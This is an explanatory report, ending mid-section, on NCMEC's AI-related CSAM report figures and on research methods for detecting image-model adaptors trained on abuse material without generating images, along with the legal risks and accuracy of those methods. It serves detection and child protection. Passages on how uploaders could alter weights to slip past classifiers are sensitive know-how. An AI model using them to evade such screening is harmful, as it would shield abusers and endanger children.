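None of the reports was actionable when NCMEC passed them on, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. An Amazon representative had told NCMEC that the company designed its systems not to keep information about the content or the user. But Amazon later reviewed the matches and found web addresses for some of the confirmed images. Without an address, a hotline can't ask a website to remove the picture, and other developers may keep collecting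 it.

By August 2026, Amazon was having people confirm matches from the public web before reporting them, and its reports included source addresses and file names, according to NCMEC's update to Grassley. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* summarises the update but gives no scan count for 2026, so it is unclear how far the false positive rate has fallen.

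### Reading the 1.5 million reports

NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Many people have mistaken these figures for counts of AI-generated abuse images. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 total as follows.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training-data scans | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies said they found in training data | 12,000+ |
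| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what kind | 133,000+ |

The categories add up to about 1.43 million, so some 70,000 reports are unaccounted for. The second row is also hard to reconcile with an NCMEC official's statement to Bloomberg in January 2026 that companies other than Amazon had collectively made "a handful of reports" from their training data.

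Scans of training data account for about three-quarters of the increase in AI-related reports from 2024 to 2025, and Amazon has since retracted nearly all of its share. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000, still six times the 2024 total of 67,000. The Childlight Global Child Safety Institute uses "more than 400,000", according to IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%*, and warns that changes in detection and reporting may explain part of the rise. The 2024 total is also uncertain. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year, according to Pfefferkorn, and if it marked them all as AI-related, they made up almost half of the total.

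Much of the confusion came from the reporting form, which had a single box marked "Generative AI" that companies ticked for anything from a newly generated image to an old photograph in a training set. A New York Times article on NCMEC's figures for the first half of 2025 presented 485,000 reports as a flood of AI-generated material. About 380,000 of them came from Amazon, which says none of its reports concerned AI-generated images.

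The misreading has spread into research and policy. Kale and colleagues cite more than 440,000 reports of "AI-generated material" for the same six months. Zewe's MIT News article, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes all 1.5 million reports from 2025 as reports of AI-generated CSAM.

The files themselves provide better evidence about generated images. NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000. The Internet Watch Foundation also counts images its analysts have assessed, and its figures have risen sharply. AI-generated abuse material is a large and growing problem, but the jump to 1.5 million is a poor measure of its growth.

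### Voluntary scanning and the PROACTIV AI Data Act

American companies must report apparent CSAM once they know about it. But the reporting law doesn't require them to look for it, according to *Lost and Exploited* (Shehan, 2026), an NCMEC vice-president's testimony to a Senate subcommittee. A company that never scans its training data may therefore have nothing to report, so its low report numbers aren't evidence that the data is clean. A company that scans carefully can look worse than one that doesn't scan at all.

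Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act on 22 July 2025 to encourage more scanning. According to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), the bill would:

- direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to issue voluntary best practices for screening training data for known CSAM;
- direct the National Science Foundation to support research on finding, removing and reporting it;
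- give limited liability protection to AI companies that follow the practices and accidentally handle CSAM through automated web crawling.

The bill had not become law by the end of January 2026, when Pfefferkorn criticised its press release for repeating the misread NCMEC figures. Its liability protection could remove one reason not to scan training data, since a company that finds CSAM learns that it has been holding illegal material. According to the press release, the protection covers accidental handling of collected data, so it would not permit a developer to generate CSAM in a test.

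### From the dataset to the model

A confirmed match proves that an abuse image was in the dataset, or at the end of one of its links, when the auditor checked, but not that a particular model learned from it. The developer may have used a different part of the dataset, tried to download the image after its link had died, or filtered it out. Stability AI told Bloomberg that it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* makes the stronger claim that the models "are trained directly on CSAM". To establish this for a given model, an auditor would need the developer's record of the files that passed its filters.

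Even if the model trained on the image, the effect on its capability is unknown. According to Fortune, the Stanford researchers thought the abuse images in LAION-5B were likely to influence what models produce, and were also concerned about victims who appeared repeatedly. Their view is plausible, since models memorise repeated pictures more readily than others. But a few thousand images among billions might add little to what a model can already do by combining lawful concepts. Measuring the difference would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the abuse images and one without, and running the direct test on both. Of the four groups in Kale and colleagues' table, only the police could lawfully do all of this.

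Finding no CSAM in the training data does not prove that a model cannot produce it. Scans miss an unknown number of images that are not on lists of known material, and Kale and colleagues treat it as an open question whether removing even 99.9% of the CSAM in a dataset would stop a model from learning to produce it. Even a model trained on no abuse images could gain the ability through concept fusion or later fine-tuning.

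Developers still have good reason to audit before training, because removing an image then keeps the victim's picture out of the model, whether or not the removal reduces the model's capabilities. After training, the most reliable remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the image, which can be prohibitively expensive. Kale and colleagues note that adversarial prompts can defeat cheaper methods for making a model "unlearn" a concept, and that these methods offer only probabilistic guarantees.

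### Recovering training images from the model

When the training data is unavailable, an auditor might try to recover it from the model. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in one image generator's training set and generated 500 images from each caption. Among these 175 million images, they found about a hundred near-copies of training pictures.

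This method doesn't avoid the legal problem, because an auditor who used it to look for CSAM would be running the direct test. A failed attempt would also prove little, since Carlini and colleagues recovered so few pictures even when they knew the captions and chose the most favourable cases.

A related technique, membership inference, tests whether a model was trained on a particular picture. For a diffusion model, the tester adds noise to the picture and measures how accurately the model predicts that noise. Unusually high accuracy suggests that the picture was in the training data. This doesn't require generating a new image from a prompt, but the tester does need the suspected abuse image, which few people may legally possess.

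Data attribution estimates which training examples contributed most to a given output. Kale and colleagues suggest that it could help identify the samples that enable a model to produce CSAM. An investigator could apply it to a seized AI-generated image instead of generating a new one, but would still need access to the model and its training data. Kale and colleagues also call for extraction methods that require neither direct prompting nor further training.

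### Fine-tunes with no data record

Most fine-tuned models shared online come without a dataset to audit. Someone can train an adaptor on a small private collection of pictures and upload only the finished file. A hosting platform could ask for a description of the training data but would have no way to check it. Kale and colleagues recommend requiring developers to disclose whether they filtered their training data for CSAM. This could work for companies that build large general-purpose models, but it would do little about an anonymous uploader who deliberately trained on abuse images.

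Some platforms already apply hash matching to the model file itself, blocking uploads that match lists of models known to be optimised for CSAM, according to Kale and colleagues. These lists use exact hashes, so they catch only identical copies. They miss modified versions and any adaptor that investigators haven't already found.

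## How can a fine-tuned image model be examined without producing an image?

A platform that receives an adaptor without its training data can usually get the base model that the adaptor modifies. Researchers have developed several ways to use the adaptor file and the base model to infer what the training data contained, without generating an image.

Uploaders' descriptions are hard to check and often incomplete. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions and embedded training records of 63,288 image adaptors from a large hosting platform. About 21% had a detailed training record, including information about the images and captions. Another 45% came from a program that records little more than the base model, the number of training steps and a single trigger word (a word in the prompt that brings out what the adaptor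 learned). In *What Lurks Within?*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 100,200 adaptors and found that most listed no trigger word. Even where prompting is legal, a tester who doesn't know the word may prompt the model many times without seeing what the adaptor does.

### The screening task

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari et al., 2026), a paper from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, treats the problem as a prediction task. Let Δ be all the weight changes in an adaptor, with one correction BA for each layer it modifies. For a harmful category such as CSAM, let y(Δ) be 1 if somebody fine-tuned the adaptor directly on material from that category, and 0 otherwise. The auditor must predict y(Δ) from the base model and Δ, without any training data or outputs.

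The prediction has two stages. A fixed procedure Φ turns the adaptor into a list of numbers, which I will call its signature, and a classifier g sorts signatures into harmful and harmless. The auditor trains g on n adaptors with known labels, choosing the g that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(y(Δᵢ), g(Φ(Δᵢ))) + λ‖g‖²

The first term is the average penalty ℓ for wrong predictions. The second discourages large coefficients, with a strength set by λ, so that the classifier is less likely to fit the quirks of a small set of examples.

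To train g for CSAM, the auditor needs some adaptors already known to have been trained on abuse imagery. Authorised organisations kept these files, and Suriyakumar and colleagues tested their method on them under legal safeguards, without ever possessing them. A laboratory without an authorised partner could not repeat this part of the work.

The task is narrower than Zewe's description of it, which is finding out whether a model can produce CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that an adaptor has no capability in isolation, since the result depends on how people use it. Someone might load two adaptors at once or merge several models, and the combination could do something that no single file was trained to do. Correctly predicting y(Δ) = 0 therefore doesn't show that the adapted model is safe. Nor does a label of 1 show that the adaptor works, because some of the adaptors that the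 researchers trained on lawful material for their experiments had only one training step, which would barely change the base model.

### Requirements for a signature

Suriyakumar and colleagues set three requirements for Φ:

- **No generation.** The auditor must be able to compute the signature from the adaptor and the base model alone, without designing prompts, generating outputs or having people review anything.
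- **Scale.** The signature must be much smaller than the full set of weights, and cheap enough to compute for every upload.
- **Robustness.** The signature should reflect the harmful content and not incidental features of how somebody made the adaptor.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet, because a classifier can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. One possible shortcut is to use traces of the training procedure. The researchers found that adaptors for adult content on one public platform had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for other adaptors. (The rank is the number r that sets the size of the two stored tables.) A classifier could score well on such a collection by detecting large adaptors. It could also learn dataset identity, meaning the peculiarities of a particular image collection. If every harmful example came from grainy video stills, the classifier might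 learn to recognise the grain. The auditor wants the classifier to use content signal, which stays the same when the dataset and training settings change.

The researchers test whether a classifier can use the signature to distinguish adaptors trained on two different harmless datasets. If it can do so easily, the signature contains information about the dataset. If the signature reflected only whether the training content was harmful, the classifier could not distinguish these adaptors but could still separate harmless adaptors from harmful ones.

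Suriyakumar and colleagues argue for ignoring superficial traces because uploaders can change them without changing what the adaptor does. A classifier that depends on these traces will stop working once uploaders start changing them. I think this is a good reason not to rely on such traces alone, but a weaker reason to ignore them completely, since the harm is so serious and many uploaders may not bother to hide them.

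### Reading the weights directly

The simplest approach never runs the model. For each layer, the auditor takes the table of weight changes and flattens it, writing all its entries in one long column, vec(Δ). A layer with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns gives a column of a million numbers. The auditor then multiplies this column by a fixed table of random numbers, R, to get a much shorter list:

Φ(Δ) = R vec(Δ)

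This is called random projection. It roughly preserves the distances between adaptors, so two files with similar weight changes will usually have similar short lists. Suriyakumar and colleagues keep 256 numbers per layer, train a classifier on them, and use this as the baseline for their own method.

Random projection treats every direction of change as equally important, although some changes greatly affect the picture and others hardly affect it. It also preserves size, so doubling every number in the adaptor doubles the signature, and the classifier can easily use size as a shortcut. The signature has 256 numbers for each of many layers, but only a few dozen known CSAM adaptors are available for training, so a classifier can easily find coincidental patterns.

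Africa and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, try to keep the useful part of the weights and discard their size. They start from a simplified picture of what an adaptor does to one layer:

ΔW = γwaᵀ, so that ΔW x = γ(aᵀx)w

Here x is the layer's input, the pattern a determines when the adaptor acts, w is the pattern it adds to the layer's output, and γ is the strength. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, splits any table of weight changes into pieces of this form and ranks them by strength. The researchers keep only the output pattern of the strongest piece, u₁, scaled to length 1.

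For example, if w is (0.6, 0.8), a is (1, 0) and γ is 2, the table ΔW has rows (1.2, 0) and (1.6, 0), and u₁ is (0.6, 0.8). Doubling every entry in the table raises γ to 4 but does not change u₁. The signature joins the u₁ of each selected layer, which gives 12,480 numbers for the smallest model studied.

A real adaptor may contain several subjects, and the strongest piece may represent only one of them. Keeping more pieces per layer helps only if one of them represents the harmful subject.

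The researchers also avoid using illegal training examples. They train their classifier on harmless adaptors, including some fine-tuned on synthetic faces of different apparent ages, and propose using it to flag uploads that resemble the child-related ones. The harmless adaptors are again a stand-in, and the researchers have not tested the classifier on adaptors made for CSAM.

### Comparing errors on sample pictures

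Yuan and colleagues' method, prompt-agnostic image-free auditing (PAIA), tests without generating a new picture whether an adaptor has learned a specific concept, such as a celebrity or a cartoon character. The auditor supplies a few pictures of the concept, runs the model on them, and checks whether the adaptor has made the model better at removing noise from them.

The model works on the compressed version of each picture, z₀. The auditor mixes it with random noise ε:

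zₜ = √αₜ z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) ε

The number t says how noisy the mixture is, and αₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises from 0 to its maximum, T. The model receives zₜ and predicts ε. Let eₜ(W) be the average squared difference between the predicted and actual noise when the model has weights W. If W′ are the weights after adding the adaptor, the calibrated error is

Cₜ = eₜ(W′) − eₜ(W)

Suppose the base model's error on pictures of a cartoon character is 0.20 and the adapted model's is 0.14, so the calibrated error is −0.06. On unrelated pictures, the two errors are 0.20 and 0.21, so the calibrated error is +0.01. The lower value for the character suggests that the adaptor learned it.

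The auditor doesn't know the right prompt, and this matters more at some noise levels than at others. A model generates a picture by going from high t to low t. The overall structure forms at high t, where the errors best distinguish one concept from another but the prompt also has the most influence. For t above T/2, Yuan and colleagues therefore leave out the adaptor's changes to the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt affects the picture. For t at or below T/2, they use the whole adaptor. This lets them replace the uploader's own wording with an automatically written caption or even an empty prompt.

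The full procedure has four steps:

1. Collect pictures that the adapted model should not have learned to make, and compute their calibrated errors at several noise levels.
2. Train an outlier detector on these errors, so that it learns what unfamiliar pictures look like to this model.
3. Compute the same errors for a few pictures of the target concept.
4. Conclude that the model has learned the concept if its errors are outliers.

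"Image-free" here means that the auditor generates no image. Step 3 still needs images of the target concept, and Yuan and colleagues used ten per model in tests on public adaptors. For CSAM these would be abuse images, and Suriyakumar and colleagues say this makes the method unlawful for this purpose. Their objection is decisive for a hosting platform or a university. It is less clear for a hotline or police unit that may already hold such images, although a hotline would still need to check that its permissions cover adding noise to them and running a suspect model on the result.

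PAIA is also a poor fit for such a broad category. It relies on example images, and while ten pictures can represent one character fairly well, ten abuse images could not represent every kind of abuse image. Yuan and colleagues found that many of the method's errors involved closely related concepts, such as characters from the same film. Using lawful pictures of children and of adults as the examples would avoid the legal problem, but it would only be another component test.

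### Gaussian probing

In their own method, Suriyakumar and colleagues feed the adapted model random noise and record how its internal layers respond. They use no sample pictures or prompts. The noise is Gaussian, meaning its numbers are drawn independently from a bell curve. A diffusion model normally starts from the same kind of noise when it makes a picture.

The auditor adds the adaptor to its base model and draws m arrays of noise, ν₁ to νₘ, each the same size as the model's latent state. These arrays are the probes. For each probe, the auditor runs T denoising steps and records the activations hₜ(Δ, ν) of one or more chosen layers at every step. Averaging over the steps gives one list of numbers per probe:

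h̄(Δ, ν) = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ(Δ, ν)

The ideal signature would average this over all possible noise:

Ψ(Δ) = E[h̄(Δ, ν)]

where E means the expected value when ν is Gaussian noise. Nobody can run every possible probe, so the auditor uses the average over the m probes as an estimate, which statisticians call a Monte Carlo estimate:

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ h̄(Δ, νⱼ)

A linear classifier then multiplies each number in the signature by a learned weight and adds up the results.

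Here is a small example with two probes, three steps and a layer that has only two activations. The numbers are made up.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Probe 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |

The adaptor's signature is the average of (2, 1) and (1, 1), which is (1.5, 1). Suppose the trained classifier has weights of 2 and −1. The adaptor's score is then 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2. If the threshold for flagging is 1.5, the auditor flags the adaptor.

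The researchers used 30 denoising steps per probe, with 1,024 probes per adaptor in controlled experiments and 512 for the CSAM adaptors of the two smaller base models. For the largest base model, computing limits and security restrictions around the CSAM adaptors limited them to four probes. With 512 probes, the auditor has to run the denoising network 15,360 times for each adaptor. This takes substantial computing power, but the runs can happen in parallel, and the signature is the same length whatever the adaptor's rank.

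The random error in the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of probes, so it is about 11 times larger with four probes than with 512. Part of this error may not matter, because the researchers start every adaptor from the same noise and use a denoising procedure that adds no further randomness. If an unusual probe shifts all the signatures in the same way, the differences between adaptors stay the same.

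The researchers also prove that the estimate approaches Ψ(Δ) as m grows, and that if a clear gap separates the ideal signatures of harmful and harmless adaptors, a suitable classifier will be right once m is large enough. Only experiments on real adaptors can show whether such a gap exists. In a small first test, the method caught every CSAM adaptor.

The choice of layers matters too. Earlier research found that a layer in the middle of one common type of denoising network contains information about what a picture shows, so Suriyakumar and colleagues started there. They then added layers from other parts of the network because no single layer was best on every measure. Some adaptors change only the text encoder, the part of the system that turns a prompt into numbers. Recording only the denoising network's activations misses these adaptors, so in their controlled experiments they also recorded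 the text encoder's activations.

### From a weight change to an activation shift

An adaptor changes weights, but Gaussian probing measures activations. For a small change, calculus gives an approximate relation between the two:

hₜ(Δ, ν) − hₜ(0, ν) ≈ Jₜ(ν) vec(Δ)

The left side is the difference between the adapted model's activations and the base model's, for the same noise and step. Jₜ(ν) is a Jacobian, a table in which each entry is the change in one activation per unit change in one weight of the base model.

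Suppose an activation has a sensitivity of 3 to one weight and 0 to another, and an adaptor changes the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 0.4. The activation shifts by 3 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.3. The second weight changes four times as much as the first, but its change has no effect on this activation.

Averaging both sides over steps and probes gives

Φ(Δ) − Φ(0) ≈ J̄ vec(Δ)

where J̄ is the average of the sensitivity tables. This has the same form as random projection, R vec(Δ), but with the model's own sensitivities in place of random numbers. Weight changes that affect the model's computation count for more, and those that make no difference drop out. The relation also gives some reason to expect that a simple linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless adaptors, if the two groups shift the activations in consistently different ways.

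The approximation holds only for small changes, and an adaptor that transforms a model's pictures may not make a small change. Each denoising step also starts from the result of the previous one, so errors in the approximation can build up over 30 steps. The signature also still depends on the size of the adaptor's weights. Doubling every number in the adaptor doubles the approximate activation shift and leaves only its direction unchanged. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that adaptors with the same effect on the model should have similar signatures even if their weights differ in size. That is reasonable, but changing the size of an adaptor's weights usually changes its effect too, unless the user compensates by loading it at a different strength.

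### Does the method really generate nothing?

Gaussian probing decodes no outputs and renders no images, as Suriyakumar and colleagues say, but it does run the denoising process that the model uses to make pictures. At the end of a complete run, the latent state is a finished picture in compressed form, and the decoder only has to turn it into pixels.

Suriyakumar told Zewe that "we never run the model all the way to the end". He may mean that they leave out only the decoder, which would still produce a fully denoised latent state, or that they also stop before the last denoising steps. The paper describes 30 steps but doesn't specify whether these complete the process. Africa and colleagues also used 30 steps when they reproduced the method for comparison, and they described the result as "a full denoising trajectory per adapter".

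The software can stop partway through the last pass through the network, once it has recorded the chosen layer's activations. The paper describes recording activations during passes "up to the layers of interest". Every earlier step needs a complete pass, because the network's output determines the next latent state. Stopping early in the last pass skips the final update, so the latest latent state still contains a little noise, but a decoder could probably still turn it into a recognisable picture.

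The auditor doesn't decode the latent states, so nobody knows what images they encode. Because the auditor gives no prompt, the images could show almost anything. But the method relies on an adaptor changing the model's behaviour even without a prompt. If the adaptor was made for CSAM and the auditor runs hundreds of probes, it would be unsafe to assume that none of the latent states encodes an abuse image.

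#### The wording of the statutes

Under American law, the question is again whether stored data "is capable of conversion into a visual image", a phrase from the main federal definition on GovInfo, the US government's publishing service. The obscenity statute, also on GovInfo, uses nearly the same words. Congress added this wording to the main definition in 1996, according to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal law, so it long predates diffusion models.

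On a plain reading, a finished latent state fits this wording quite well, because it is data in electronic form that a standard decoder can convert into an image. The definition also includes undeveloped film, which holds a picture that nobody can see until somebody develops the film. This makes it harder to argue that a latent state falls outside the definition just because the decoder is missing.

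The British wording is similar. *Part VII Obscenity and Pornography and Videos*, the part of a 1994 Act that extended the *Protection of Children Act 1978* to pseudo-photographs, includes electronically stored data "which is capable of conversion into a pseudo-photograph". According to *Indecent Images*, by the law firm Kangs Solicitors, the British offence of "making" an image also covers downloading an image, opening an attachment and storing an image on a computer.

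These are readings of the statutory text, not accounts of how courts have treated latent states. A tester could make several replies:

- **The data was not stored.** A latent state may exist in a computer's working memory for a fraction of a second before the next one replaces it. In 2008 Congress added data "transmitted by any means, whether or not stored in a permanent format", according to GovInfo's notes on the amendments. A tester could argue that Congress would not have needed this addition if the older wording already covered temporary data. But working memory is arguably a form of electronic storage, and an auditor who sends latent states between machines may come within the 2008 wording.
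- **The data does not depict abuse.** An early latent state decodes to little more than noise, and a later one may decode to something harmless. To prove otherwise, a prosecutor would have to recover or recreate the latent state and decode it. This reply is strong for the early steps and much weaker for the last few.
- **The tester did not intend to make an image.** The main federal offences require a person to act knowingly, and Kangs Solicitors say that the British offence requires a deliberate act. An auditor who draws random noise and gives no prompt is not asking for an abuse image. But someone who runs an adaptor because they suspect it was made for CSAM can hardly claim to be surprised by what it might produce.
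- **The argument proves too much.** If data counts whenever a program could turn it into an illegal image, then a general-purpose model's weights might count too, since running the model could produce one. A court would have to draw a line somewhere. It could still draw it after the finished latent state, which needs only a decoder and already determines one particular picture.

The defences don't remove the risk. In the United States, a person charged with possession under the obscenity statute has a defence if they had fewer than three depictions and promptly destroyed or reported them. An audit with 512 probes could easily produce three or more. In Britain, according to the wording in UNODC's *Database of Legislation*, the "legitimate reason" defence covers distributing, showing or possessing an image, but not making one. A separate exception covers making an image when necessary to prevent,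 detect or investigate crime. A platform that screens uploads might be able to use it, but would have to show that running the model was necessary.

Gaussian probing seems much safer legally than prompting for CSAM and decoding the result, but a laboratory that produces no image could still produce a "visual depiction" under these statutes. It should get legal advice before it runs the method on suspect adaptors, even if it never installs a decoder.

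#### Reducing the legal risk

An auditor could reduce the risk by running only the early steps, whose latent states are still mostly noise. The published classifier uses averages over all 30 steps, so someone would first have to test whether the early ones contain enough information. The auditor could also delete each latent state immediately and keep only the averaged activations. Averaging over hundreds of probes mixes the traces of many pictures, so it is much harder to argue that the saved signature could be converted into any one of them. Suriyakumar and colleagues' software produces separate activations for each probe and step before averaging, so an auditor would also have to decide how long to keep those.

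Methods that only read the weights avoid this problem because they never run the model, so they create no latent state. The auditor still has to possess the suspect adaptor, which may itself be an offence.

### Why the probes stay random

Random noise is probably not the most informative input. Other researchers who study models through their responses start with random probes and keep the adjustments that help a classifier tell one group of models from another. Probes optimised this way might give better results, or the same results from fewer runs.

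Suriyakumar and colleagues chose not to optimise inputs for CSAM adaptors. The input that best distinguishes a CSAM adaptor from a harmless one might make the CSAM adaptor produce abuse imagery, so the optimisation could find such an input even if nobody intended it to. They also warn that the search itself may count as intent to generate the material. An auditor who keeps adjusting an input to get a stronger response from a CSAM adaptor is doing something close to what a red-teamer does with prompts, and would find it harder to argue that any illegal latent state was accidental.

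One possible compromise is to optimise the probes on lawful adaptors, such as those trained on adult content, and then use them unchanged on suspect files. The optimisation would then never involve a CSAM adaptor. But the probes might work less well on CSAM than on the material used to design them, and they could still cause a suspect model to create an illegal latent state.

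## How well do these tests find models trained to produce abuse imagery?

Suriyakumar and colleagues compared Gaussian probing with random projection of the raw weights in three studies. The first used adaptors they had trained themselves on lawful pictures, the second used adaptors other people had shared publicly, and the third used adaptors made for CSAM. Each study is closer to real use than the one before it but controls for fewer differences between harmful and harmless files, so a good score is harder to interpret.

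Most of the results are given as AUROC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful adaptor higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two harmful adaptors score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a harmful adaptor with a harmless one, and the harmful one scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on the auditor's threshold for flagging a file. For a given threshold, recall is the share of harmful adaptors that the auditor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that the auditor flags.

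### Adaptors trained for the experiment

The controlled study used 1,000 adaptors trained on ordinary pictures and 1,000 trained on adult sexual content, across three base models of different sizes. The researchers chose the training settings at random for each adaptor, so that neither class would consistently have longer training or larger files. They also checked that the weight changes in the two classes were similar in size.

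The researchers first used five-fold cross-validation. They split the adaptors into five groups, trained a classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every group. They reported the average score. Both methods sorted the adaptors almost perfectly on all three base models. The researchers regard this as an upper limit on accuracy, since real adaptors vary in many ways that the experiment held constant or randomised.

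Each adaptor was trained for 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 steps, so if the researchers chose these values equally often, about a quarter were trained for a single step. It is surprising that a classifier could sort those almost perfectly. Perhaps even a faint change is detectable when every adaptor modifies the same base model. But the classifiers may also have picked up incidental features of the picture collections.

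Ordinary cross-validation can't rule this out, because adaptors trained on the same dataset end up in both the training and test groups. The researchers therefore ran a leave-dataset-out test. They removed all the adaptors made from one ordinary dataset and one adult dataset, trained the classifier on the rest, and tested it on the adaptors they removed. This is closer to the problem a hosting platform faces, since an anonymous uploader has usually trained on a dataset that the classifier has never seen.

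In this test, raw weights did better than Gaussian probing on the smallest and largest base models but worse on the middle one.

### Content or dataset identity

To find out why raw weights did so well, Suriyakumar and colleagues ran their pairwise test for dataset identity on both methods. A signature that reflects only content should distinguish an ordinary dataset from an adult one, but not two ordinary datasets or two adult ones from each other.

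Gaussian probing followed this pattern on the smallest and largest models, with an AUROC near 0.5 for two datasets of the same class and a high AUROC for pairs from different classes. On the middle model, it seemed to use both content and dataset identity. Raw weights could separate datasets regardless of class, most clearly on the smallest and largest models. The researchers conclude that raw weights had better leave-dataset-out scores because of artefacts in the datasets, and that Gaussian probing is more robust even where it scored lower.

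This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The pairwise test shows what information a signature contains, but a classifier trained to separate ordinary from adult content might not use all of it. In the leave-dataset-out test, the classifier could not have recognised the removed datasets because it had never seen them. It could have relied on an incidental trait that most adult datasets share, such as similar lighting or image compression. But Gaussian probing could have relied on such a trait too, and the pairwise test would not reveal it. If the ordinary datasets lacked that trait, the results would show the same pattern that the researchers attribute to content.

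The scores near 0.5 don't establish that Gaussian probing detects only sexual content. When Africa and colleagues ran it on harmless adaptors from seven categories, including birds, scenes and textures, it separated them with an AUROC of 0.986. The scores in the original study may have been low because its ordinary datasets showed similar mixtures of things, or because many of the adaptors had learned too little to differ.

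### Weight size as a shortcut

The study of publicly shared adaptors gives a better reason to distrust random projection. The researchers downloaded adaptors for the middle base model from a hosting platform and labelled them as ordinary or adult, using metadata, user reports, and a classifier run on the sample pictures shown with each file.

The paper's counts for this study don't agree. The stated total is 1,118 adaptors, but the class sizes of 493 ordinary and 525 adult adaptors add up to 1,018. The table of training settings includes data from 508 ordinary and 547 adult adaptors, each more than the stated size of its class. Changing one digit would fix the sum but not the conflict with the table. The discrepancies probably make little difference to the AUROC figures, but they make the study harder to check.

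In cross-validation, the two methods performed about equally well. However, the adult adaptors had higher median ranks, learning rates and numbers of training steps, all of which tend to produce larger weight changes. The researchers therefore trained another classifier only on the size of the change in each layer, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual weights). This classifier did about as well as random projection, which suggests that random projection was also using size.

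This reliance on an incidental feature is called shortcut learning. When the researchers superficially changed the size of the weights in the test adaptors, random projection's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

The fall in random projection's score is uncertain, because its confidence interval widened from ±0.012 to ±0.095 and still includes the old score. The score evidently fell much more in some of the five test groups than in others. An auditor would still have good reason to avoid a method whose results vary this much after a change that doesn't alter the content.

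The results of Suriyakumar and colleagues count against random projection much more than against reading weights in general, because some other methods that read the weights don't have these problems. Africa and colleagues compared several weight-based signatures on 957 harmless adaptors, again with randomised training settings. Size alone gave an AUROC of 0.850, so it seems to carry some information about the subject as well as the training procedure. Their own signature, which keeps the direction of the strongest change in each layer and discards its size, gave 0.979. In a separate test of identifying the apparent age of the people in the training pictures, the signature's AUROC was 0.992 both before and after a change in weight size.

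### The CSAM test

In the final study, Suriyakumar and colleagues compared the CSAM adaptors held by authorised organisations with around 1,000 ordinary and adult adaptors from a public platform. The classifier labelled each adaptor as ordinary, adult or CSAM. As before, the researchers averaged the results over five test groups.

Gaussian probing labelled every CSAM adaptor correctly. Random projection separated CSAM from the other two classes with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.87, and its results varied a lot between test groups. The table gives the results for Gaussian probing. The recall bounds follow from the sample sizes and are not in the paper.

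| Base model | CSAM adaptors detected | Lower 95% bound on recall | Ordinary adaptors labelled CSAM | Adult adaptors labelled CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 18 of 18 | 85% | under 1% | about 2–4% |
| Middle | 34 of 34 | 92% | under 1% | about 2–4% |
| Largest | 74 of 74 | 96% | 4.21% | 1.90% |

The false positive rates in the main text and the figure caption seem to disagree. According to the main text, the largest model has the highest rates, at 4.21% for ordinary adaptors and 1.90% for adult ones. The caption gives a range of 2–4% for adult adaptors across the models. Both can be right if 1.90% was rounded to 2% for the bottom of the caption's range and at least one smaller model is closer to 4%. The largest model would then have the highest rate only for ordinary adaptors.

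The classifier for the largest model confused ordinary adaptors with CSAM ones more often than it did adult adaptors. This is odd because the researchers describe adult content as the harder comparison, and the errors on the smaller models fit that description. Something other than sexual content may have caused many of the errors on the largest model.

Random projection was also a weak method to compare against, because its signatures are very long relative to the small number of CSAM adaptors. A better weight-based signature might need fewer examples. In one test by Africa and colleagues, their signature reached an AUROC of about 0.87 with only three training adaptors per category, and about 0.97 with 80. Those adaptors were harmless and each had one clear subject, so CSAM adaptors could well be harder to identify. Nobody has published a comparison of this signature with Gaussian probing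 on CSAM files.

### The claim of 100% accuracy

Zewe writes that the procedure identified CSAM adaptors "with 100 percent accuracy", and news outlets have repeated the figure. For instance, the Croatian news site tportal attributes it to MIT News in *Novi test razotkriva opasne AI modele bez stvaranja ilegalnog sadržaja*.

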